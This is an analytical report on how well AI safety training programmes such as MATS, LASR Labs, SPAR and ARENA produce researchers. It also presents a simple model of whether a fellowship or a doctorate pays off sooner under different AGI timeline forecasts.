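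Even these figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each model on the same 55 to 67 people it had used to fit the model. With so few people, measures unrelated to performance can appear to predict it. For example, nine such measures would appear to explain about 17% of the variation among 55 fellows (9 ÷ 54).

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines a coding test called CodeSignal. If you picked one successful and one unsuccessful applicant at random, the successful one would have the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlation between scores and mentors' ratings was −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 in the three cohorts. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

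Coding ability may still matter despite these results, because mentors only rate the people a programme admits. Suppose a programme admits anyone whose scores for coding and research add up to at least 12, and that both skills matter equally for the work. Omar gets in with 9 for coding and 3 for research, and Priya gets in with 3 and 9. Their mentors give them the same rating, so coding scores and ratings appear unrelated. An applicant with 3 for both would have done worse than either of them, but was rejected and so never rated. The test may still help to rule people out, even if it is a poor way to choose among those good enough to be admitted.

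The ratings are also rather crude. A single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation across the four qualities, so mentors who liked a fellow's work tended to rate the fellow highly on all four. The four qualities do not include the ability to choose a good research question.

The research plan comes closer to testing that ability, but its grade doesn't predict much either. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between a plan's grade and the mentor's rating fell from 0.23 in cohort 7 to 0.06 in cohort 9. Grades had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. Planning research may be a separate skill from carrying it out, or the grades may be unreliable. To find out, MATS would have to check which fellows were leading good projects several years later.

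Applications predict publications somewhat better than they predict ratings. Given one fellow who published and one who didn't, the model ranked the published fellow higher 72% to 78% of the time, although MATS again tested the model on the same people it was fitted to. In cohorts 8 and 9, the strongest predictor was the fellow's publication record before MATS. Part of the publication rate is therefore probably a selection effect, since some fellows already knew how to write papers.

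### Where alumni work

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. About two-thirds of them reported a publication since MATS, and a third had a paper at a top conference. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so it treats the results as an upper bound on its effect.

For publications, this bias may be fairly small. Among respondents from cohorts 5 to 7, 78% reported a publication, while the tracker found one for 73% of everyone in those cohorts. But the survey took place more than six months before the tracker analysis, so the gap would probably have been somewhat larger if both had been done at the same time. The two sources may also have counted different things as publications.

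The survey's employment figures are much harder to believe. Its table lists about 95% of respondents as working at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies. Some safety researchers work at those companies, but the overlap looks far too large. The table also lists all four respondents from the 2024 extension as working at frontier companies. MATS followed up with 18 people from that extension about five months after it ended and found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier company and done so. Several could have joined one since then, but a mistake in classifying the answers seems more likely.

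The results of that earlier follow-up were less encouraging. Five months after the extension, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, often as independent researchers, and three of the 18 were unemployed. These figures are also old, and the number of safety jobs may have changed a lot since 2024.

MATS reports that about 80% of all its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. An outside analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, examined more than 600 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, and also found that around 80% were still in the field, a result it describes as preliminary. This makes the MATS figure more credible as a description of where alumni work, but not as a measure of the programme's effect, because many of them already wanted to work on safety when they applied.

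The 2025 respondents most often credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills (32 people) and strengthening their CV (30). Twenty-four mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The written summary wrongly describes skills as less important than connections and credentials. The distinction between skills and credentials matters to a funder because, if a fellow gets a job through a better CV and the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the fellow gains more than the field does.

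### Other programmes

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship in which its researchers supervise outside engineers and scientists. According to Anthropic, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. Anthropic also said that over 80% of fellows in an earlier group of cohorts had produced papers. These figures could differ even if fellows have not become less productive, because recent fellows have had less time to publish and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it. The first cohort was also due to work for six months instead of four.

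More than 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on safety at Anthropic. A fellowship like this gives an employer four months to judge someone's research before offering them a permanent job, so it could improve hiring even if fellows learned nothing.

LASR Labs in London has the shortest planned time to a first paper. Participants spend one week assessing possible projects, then work in teams of three or four and submit a paper within the next 12 weeks. According to LASR Labs, the NeurIPS conference accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. Newcomers can evidently contribute to respectable research within a few months with close supervision and a well-chosen question. But a team's paper doesn't show which members could have led the project.

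LASR Labs tells applicants that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years. It also reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Its participants have ranged from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google, and some already had most of the skills when they arrived, so completing a thirteen-week project doesn't mean that they all became researchers in that time.

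SPAR is a part-time, remote programme that pairs aspiring researchers with mentors for three months. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* says that most projects lead to papers or preprints with participants as co-authors, but gives no figures. Because this claim is about projects rather than people, it doesn't show how many participants dropped out or made only a small contribution.

ARENA teaches machine learning skills for safety work in five weeks and doesn't aim to produce papers. It judges itself by the quality of its participants, what they learn, their links with other safety researchers and whether they move into the field sooner. ARENA reported that at the end of its sixth programme, four participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, while 23 were still applying for such jobs or planning to.

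People often go through several of these programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. Suppose Tomas spends three months in SPAR, waits half a year, joins MATS for a year and then gets a safety job. Both programmes can count him as a success, but neither will record that it took him almost two years. Adding up their results would also count him twice.

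### Does useful work follow within a year?

Some people who fund and run these programmes think that new entrants become useful much faster than academic careers would suggest. Asya Bergal (username abergal), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, wrote in the discussion of the 2026 post *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that people, including some university students, often go from getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. Her team funds MATS and many similar programmes, so she has seen many careers but also has an interest in the programmes' success.

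abergal limited the claim to "many cases", without saying how many, and did not define useful work. In that form it is probably true. Three in five fellows from cohort 8 of MATS had a publication after about a year, and LASR teams submit papers sooner than that. A typical newcomer could still take much longer. People who never became useful are also less likely to come to a funder's attention.

The time researchers take to become productive also depends on when one starts counting. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, began to take the prospect of advanced AI seriously around 2020, during a doctorate in physics. He then took an introductory course, joined the MATS pilot and became one of the programme's leaders in late 2022. This was soon after he joined the pilot, but about two years after he became interested in the subject. MATS's publication figures count from the start of the programme, so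 they leave out any preparation fellows did before it.

Kairos (2026), which runs SPAR and supports university groups, used to think that its best participants took one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to urgency, with more people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start safety work immediately.

The estimate of five to nine months covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of university group organisers in its programme. A funder therefore shouldn't apply it to everyone a programme trains. Kairos doesn't define impact precisely, and its evidence seems to concern how fast people move into safety work, which is an earlier milestone than good research. It also identified about 80 former participants in full-time roles at safety organisations, but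 didn't say out of how many.

Another participant in the discussion of Bergal's post was much less hopeful, guessing that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety in the next year would never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. Someone replied that most of the value of AI safety work comes from things other than research, such as helping people to understand the risks. If so, a first paper is the wrong milestone for many trainees. But AI systems could improve faster than the trainees who do plan to become researchers, so becoming useful by today's standards within a year might not be enough for them.

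### The missing comparison

The main gap in these records is the lack of a comparison group. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes and found that none had published one, whether by following rejected applicants, matching participants with similar people or selecting participants at random. Where programmes discussed what would have happened without them, they relied on participants' opinions. The audit estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

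MATS has better records of its unsuccessful applicants than the index cards that Azoulay and colleagues used for the NIH programme. The 63 people on its 2026 waiting list came close to getting a place, and MATS knows how each of them scored. It could follow them and the lowest-ranked people who received offers from the same mentors, and compare what the two groups were doing two years later. Some people on the list would get in later or join another programme, so MATS would have to record that too.

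Regression discontinuity at the earlier cut-off, where about 600 applicants advanced, wouldn't work nearly as well. Mentors ranked almost none of the lowest-scoring applicants who advanced, so those just above the cut-off were hardly more likely to join MATS than those just below it.

The records also lack a measure of research quality. Fellows in the cohort 8 extension had an average of 8.3 citations by May 2026, but that mostly reflects how recent their papers were and what other people were working on. A programme could ask independent safety researchers to assess a random sample of its fellows' work, mixed with papers by similar people who had not taken part, without telling them who wrote each piece. Until someone collects this information, a funder can estimate how soon a MATS fellow is likely to publish, but has to guess how much of the work is valuable and how much of it MATS caused.

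## Estimating when a training investment pays off

The value of training an alignment researcher depends on how soon they start useful work, how much they then produce, and how long human research continues to matter. A simple model can combine these factors. Its inputs are too uncertain for a funder to rely on the totals, but it is useful for comparing routes into the field and identifying which uncertainties could change a decision.

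### A simple model

Count time from the day training starts. A trainee begins useful work after L years and then produces q units of research a year. One unit is a researcher-year, the amount an ordinary former fellow produces in a year. Work stops counting at the deadline, which has the same chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't already arrived. If the median deadline is m years away, the chance that it still lies ahead after t years is

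2^(−t/m)

With a median of 5 years, the chance that the deadline has not yet arrived is 50% after five years and 25% after ten. In any given year, a deadline that has not yet arrived has about a 13% chance of arriving, compared with 29% for a median of 2 years and 7% for a median of 10.

The trainee produces something only if the deadline hasn't arrived by the time they are ready, which has a probability of 2^(−L/m). They then have some time left. On average it is m/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 × m, which is longer than the median because a few deadlines come very late. This average doesn't shrink as the years pass, since the yearly chance never changes. Multiplying the probability, the average time left and the yearly rate gives

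expected output = q × (m/ln 2) × 2^(−L/m)

Integrating q × 2^(−t/m) from L to infinity gives the same answer, because work done at each moment after L counts in proportion to the chance that the deadline is still ahead.

For example, if the median deadline is 5 years, a fellow who starts useful work after half a year (L = 0.5) at a rate of 1 has an expected output of 7.2 × 0.93, or about 6.7 researcher-years.

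The payoff horizon is the time until a training investment has returned most of its expected value. In this model, the investment has returned half of its expected value after L + m years, which is 5.5 years for this fellow. The deadline has probably arrived by then, so the other half comes from the less likely cases in which it arrives late and the fellow has many years to work.

### A fellowship compared with a doctorate

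Now compare the fellow with a doctoral student who starts full-time useful work after five years. These inputs, like the others below, are illustrations rather than estimates. If the student produces nothing useful before finishing, the doctorate has to multiply their later output by

2^(4.5/m)

to match the fellowship, because the student starts 4.5 years later.

Most doctoral students do some research before they finish, so a fairer version has the student working at half the fellow's rate from year 1.5 to year 5. That reduces the multiplier they need to

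2^(4.5/m) − ½ × (2^(3.5/m) − 1)

| | Median deadline of 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the deadline comes before the doctorate ends | 82% | 50% | 29% |
| Multiplier needed if the student produces nothing before finishing | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Multiplier needed if the student works at half rate from year 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

No study has measured the real multiplier. The closest figures are the gains in papers from the two NIH programmes, which were 64% for the physicians and 20% for the postdoctoral fellows, or multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.2. Multipliers of that size therefore seem plausible, but 3.6 is far higher than either.

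### Retention, talent and mentors' time

Suppose that 80% of fellows go on to do safety research, but only 60% of doctoral students do, because some drop out and others switch to a different subject. With a median deadline of 5 years, the average fellow's expected output falls from 6.7 researcher-years to 5.4. The average student contributes about 1.1 during the doctorate, so matching the fellow requires another 4.3 afterwards. If graduates were only as productive as fellows, they would average 2.2, because only 60% stay. They have to be about twice as productive as fellows to make up the difference, compared with 1.6 times if nobody left. If the same share of each group stayed, this ratio would hardly change from 1.6.

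Differences in talent don't affect the comparison if the same person would be equally talented on either route. They matter when a funder estimates the multiplier by comparing people who chose different routes. If those who chose doctorates would have been 50% more productive than the fellows anyway, they would have to produce 2.3 times as much as the fellows, rather than 1.6 times, for the doctorate to have been worth the delay.

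Mentors also give up research time. Suppose a mentor works 40 hours a week and produces four times as much as an ordinary fellow. Mentoring takes five hours a week for half a year for a fellow, or two hours a week for five years for a student. With a median deadline of 5 years, the mentor loses about 0.24 researcher-years of work by mentoring the fellow and about 0.72 by mentoring the student.

The table adds each of these changes separately to the case in which the student works at half rate:

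| Change | Median deadline of 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 80% of fellows and 60% of students stay | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Students would be 50% more productive on either route | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Mentors lose research time | 4.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Talent makes the largest difference of the three, and it matters even more when a funder is choosing whom to train. If a fifth of trainees produce half of the output, as among computer science professors, they each produce four times as much as the others on average. Retention comes next, and mentors' time matters least, though it would matter more if good mentors were so scarce that each new trainee displaced another. The deadline matters more than any of the three, since moving its median from ten years to two nearly triples the multiplier needed.

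A funder also has to subtract what trainees would have done without the programme. If a fellowship only brings someone into the field two years sooner, it adds 1.2 researcher-years if the median deadline is 2 years, 1.6 if it is 5 and 1.8 if it is 10. That is half of the fellow's expected output with a 2-year median, but only 13% with a 10-year median. Because the number of researcher-years added varies little, a funder who is unsure about the deadline can still be fairly confident that bringing people in sooner is worth something.

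### How well earlier findings fit the model

Few of the model's inputs come from AI safety itself. The table lists the best evidence for each one and the direction in which it is probably wrong:

| Input | Earlier evidence | How far it transfers | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow's delay (0.5 years) | 14% of MATS fellows had a publication after about six months and 59% after a year | Well, for a first publication | Probably too short for a typical fellow, although papers appear after the work is done |
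| Length of a doctorate (5 years) | American computer science graduates took a median of 5.7 years | Well | Too short, especially as the median leaves out people who never finished |
| Student's output (half rate) | Quebec students co-wrote about 30% of papers in natural science and engineering | Partly, since many topics have nothing to do with safety | Too high for a student working on an unrelated topic |
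| Doctorate's multiplier | Gains of 64% and 20% from two NIH programmes | Poorly, since neither programme was a doctorate | Too high if selection explains some of the gain |
| Penalty for changing field | Researchers' papers did worse further from their earlier work, but new doctoral students showed no clear loss of output | Better for established researchers than for beginners | Too high for a funder who can wait for people to catch up |
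| Retention | About 80% of MATS alumni work in safety or security, and little more than half of Quebec science students finished within five to eight years | Well for fellows, less well for students | Possibly too high for fellows, if successful alumni are easier to trace |
| Differences in talent | A fifth of computer science professors wrote half of the papers | Probably well | Too high as a measure of ability, since luck and large groups also raise output |
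| Mentors' time | MATS fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week | Well, but only as a minimum | An hour is too low, since mentors also read drafts and plan projects |
| What trainees would have done otherwise | 46% of physicians who did not attend the NIH programme took research jobs anyway | Poorly | Too low for safety applicants, who usually want to enter the field already |
| Effect of AI tools | Trials with software developers found anything from slower work to much faster work | Poorly, since no trial followed newcomers to research | Older careers probably overstate the time to a first contribution, but perhaps not the time to becoming a research lead |

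The least certain estimate in the table is the doctorate's productivity multiplier, which determines the result of the comparison. A funder can find out how long doctorates take to within a few months, but has to guess whether they make people 10% or 100% more productive.

### How soon the deadline may come

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. One of the shortest timelines comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026). It predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By that it meant an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

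Their main evidence was METR's report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. They inferred that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it, and several simple extrapolations from recent trends then put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. They were not sure why they had been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the new dates too.

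In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to such a researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but is now more sceptical. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that the METR report covers only the automation of AI research, and that AI that can improve other AI might still lack the data it needs to outperform experts in other fields. He also doubts that AI is speeding researchers up as much as they report. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use its newest AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

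His first objection is less reassuring about the deadline than about superintelligence, because AI that could do AI research but not run a law firm might still take over much of the experimental work in alignment. It might not be able to judge which alignment problems matter, though.

Longer forecasts are also common. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he gives only about a one in five chance of such AI within five years. He gave the same median in an interview in July 2026.

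The longest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey conducted in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

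Ord's forecast and the survey came before METR's report. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, while experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. This is a good reason to move the survey's dates earlier, but we can't tell by how much from 18 months of forecasting errors.

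Using each forecast as the median deadline, counted from the end of 2026, gives very different multipliers for the student who works at half rate:

| Forecast | Event | Approximate median | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 1 year | 17 |
| Ord, for Forethought | Transformative AI | 12 years | 1.2 |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 24 years | 1.1 |

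These events only approximate the deadline. Mowshowitz distinguishes when a capability arrives from when people leave the research to AI and from when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The deadline could come before a superhuman AI researcher arrives if companies have already decided how to train it. It could come years later if people still supervise the research or governments slow development.

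A funder who is unsure which forecast to believe should average the researcher-years expected under each one, rather than the dates. Suppose she gives equal weight to medians of 1 year and 12 years. A fellow produces about 1 researcher-year on average in the first case and nearly 17 in the second, so the second case accounts for most of the total. The doctorate would therefore have to multiply later output by 1.24 to match the fellowship, barely more than the 1.18 required if she were certain of the longer median. This assumes that a year of research is equally valuable in both cases. If the doctorate doubles later output, a year of work in the short case would have to be about 15 times as valuable as one in the long case for the fellowship to be the better investment.

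### Which timeline to plan for

Ryan Kidd of MATS gives similar advice in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. He worried that newcomers who expected AGI soon were dropping everything for urgent research they didn't yet have the experience to do well. He suggests that they write down how likely AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if they were certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk. They should then multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest result. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

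People who apply the rule strictly can go wrong, because they count each plan only in the scenario that inspired it. For example, a newcomer might give a 50% chance to a deadline in one year, 30% to one in six years and 20% to one in 16 years. In the table, a doctorate multiplies later output by 1.5, and the student works at half rate from year 1.5, as before.

| Deadline | Probability | Output after a fellowship | Output from a doctorate |
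|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 years | 30% | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| 16 years | 20% | 15.5 | 18.25 |
| Expected output | | 5.0 | 4.6 |

Weighted by probability, the best plan for the 16-year scenario is worth 3.65 (18.25 × 0.2), and the best plans for the other two are worth 1.65 and 0.25. A strict argmax therefore picks the doctorate, even though the fellowship has the higher expected output across all three scenarios. One reader of the post suggested the solution, which is to add up what each plan would achieve in every scenario. Kidd partly allows for this by recommending a blend of the plans, which is why he put "~" before "argmax", and by suggesting that people who dislike risk choose something that helps in all three scenarios.

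He is right that the plan needn't be based on the most likely scenario. If the doctorate doubled later output instead, its expected output would be 5.9, and it would be the better choice despite the 50% chance that the deadline comes after one year.

Another reader objected that Kidd's dates neglected the near term. The reader put most of their probability within five years, so they proposed 2024, 2026 and 2028. Kidd replied that people could choose their own dates. The choice matters because moving the nearest deadline in the table from one year to two increases the fellowship's lead from 8% to 16%. The fellow gets another year of work, while the student has barely started. Grouping every early deadline under a single year can hide the period when a fellow would be useful but a student would not.

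Readers also thought newcomers underestimated what they could do in a short time. Some people, usually with a background in machine learning, had made useful contributions within a year. Others might do more in policy or public outreach than in research. Newcomers who assume they can achieve nothing before 2028 will conclude they should plan for 2042.

### Whether the choice of a doctorate depends on timelines

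Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that AGI timelines should have little influence on whether someone does a doctorate. He used a public forecast whose median date for AGI was July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years after he wrote, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Excluding that 9%, a career delayed by six years would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, even if work after AGI were worthless. A doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would make up for the delay.

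In the payoff model, keeping 45% of the value after six years corresponds to a median deadline of 5.2 years. Lawsen added that the real loss is smaller because doctoral students already do research, and that fit should usually matter more than timelines because people differ so much in how well a doctorate suits them.

That works for long and medium timelines. Moving the median from 25 years to 20 raises the required multiplier only from 1.08 to 1.10, and someone whose output would triple after a doctorate should do one whether the median is 5 years or 10. But with a median of 2 years, they would need a multiplier of 3.6, so tripling their output would not be enough. In the discussion of Lawsen's post, Benjamin Todd agreed that a change from 25 years to 20 hardly mattered, but thought that the chance of AGI within ten years could matter a lot.

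Tristan Cook suggested that shorter timelines raise the standard of personal fit that a doctorate has to meet. The multiplier is a way to quantify that standard. Timelines seem to matter to funders as well. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated that, if short timelines turned out to be right, a funder who had been nearly certain of medium ones would achieve 40% more by switching to the best spending plan for short ones. The opposite switch would achieve 20% more.

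Lawsen's best reply, later in the discussion, was that a doctorate is more like skipping the most junior years of a career than postponing the whole career. The payoff model generously treats a former fellow as fully productive after six months. If fellows also work at half rate until year 5, the student loses only one year of half-rate work, and the multiplier needed falls to 1.7 with a median deadline of 2 years, 1.1 with a median of 5 and 1.05 with a median of 10. A funder who expects short timelines should therefore find out how productive former fellows are in their second and third years before ruling out doctorates.

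Students can also change their minds, and Lawsen pointed out that it is easier to leave a doctorate than to enter one at short notice. The option to leave is valuable because forecasts can change much faster than a student can finish. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. But leaving early only helps students who notice the change in time and have learned something useful by then.

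### Where the model breaks down

The yearly chance of the deadline probably isn't constant. Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026 for AI as good as top experts had a median of 2030, with a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2050. With the same median and a constant yearly chance, the model would give a 10% chance of arrival after about 2039. Very late deadlines favour slow training, so the model undervalues doctorates for anyone whose forecast has such a long tail. It overvalues them for someone who is sure the deadline will fall in a narrow period. If it will definitely come in four years, a fellow produces 3.5 researcher-years and a student 1.25, however good the doctorate is.

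The model also gives a year of research the same value whenever someone does it. Todd disputed this in his reply to Lawsen, arguing that an extra researcher would make less difference later because the safety community was growing quickly, and that some research has to happen in sequence. Ten people working for ten years can achieve things that a hundred people couldn't achieve in one year. If work this year is worth 15% more than the same work next year, this has the same effect as moving the median deadline from 5 years to 2.5, and the multiplier needed rises from 1.6 to 2.7.

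Later work has advantages too. People working far ahead of a danger know less about it and may study the wrong problem, which Ord (2014) calls nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Lawsen adds that research leads may become more valuable as the field grows, because newcomers need direction. If research becomes 10% more valuable each year, a median deadline of 5 years has the same effect as one of 16, and the multiplier needed falls to 1.1. Nearsightedness is presumably a smaller problem now that researchers can experiment on advanced models, but nobody has measured either effect.

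Early work can also make later researchers more productive. Ord noted that education is worth more early in a career because people have longer to use it, and that an hour spent building a movement early might yield a hundred hours of work later. In a more modest example, three years after starting, a fellow trains someone who wouldn't otherwise have entered the field. This adds 35% to the expected value of the original fellowship if the median deadline is 2 years, 66% if it is 5 and 81% if it is 10. Doctoral graduates who become good mentors could provide the same benefit, but they would start later.

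These effects are hard for any one person to plan around. In the July interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord argues that the field should cover both short and long timelines while individuals specialise in whichever suits them. He says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value because AI arrives first, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. In the payoff model, those losses correspond to median deadlines of about 16 and 5 years. Founding an institution might have that much impact, but a doctorate rarely will, so a safety funder has more reason to worry about the delay when paying for a doctorate.
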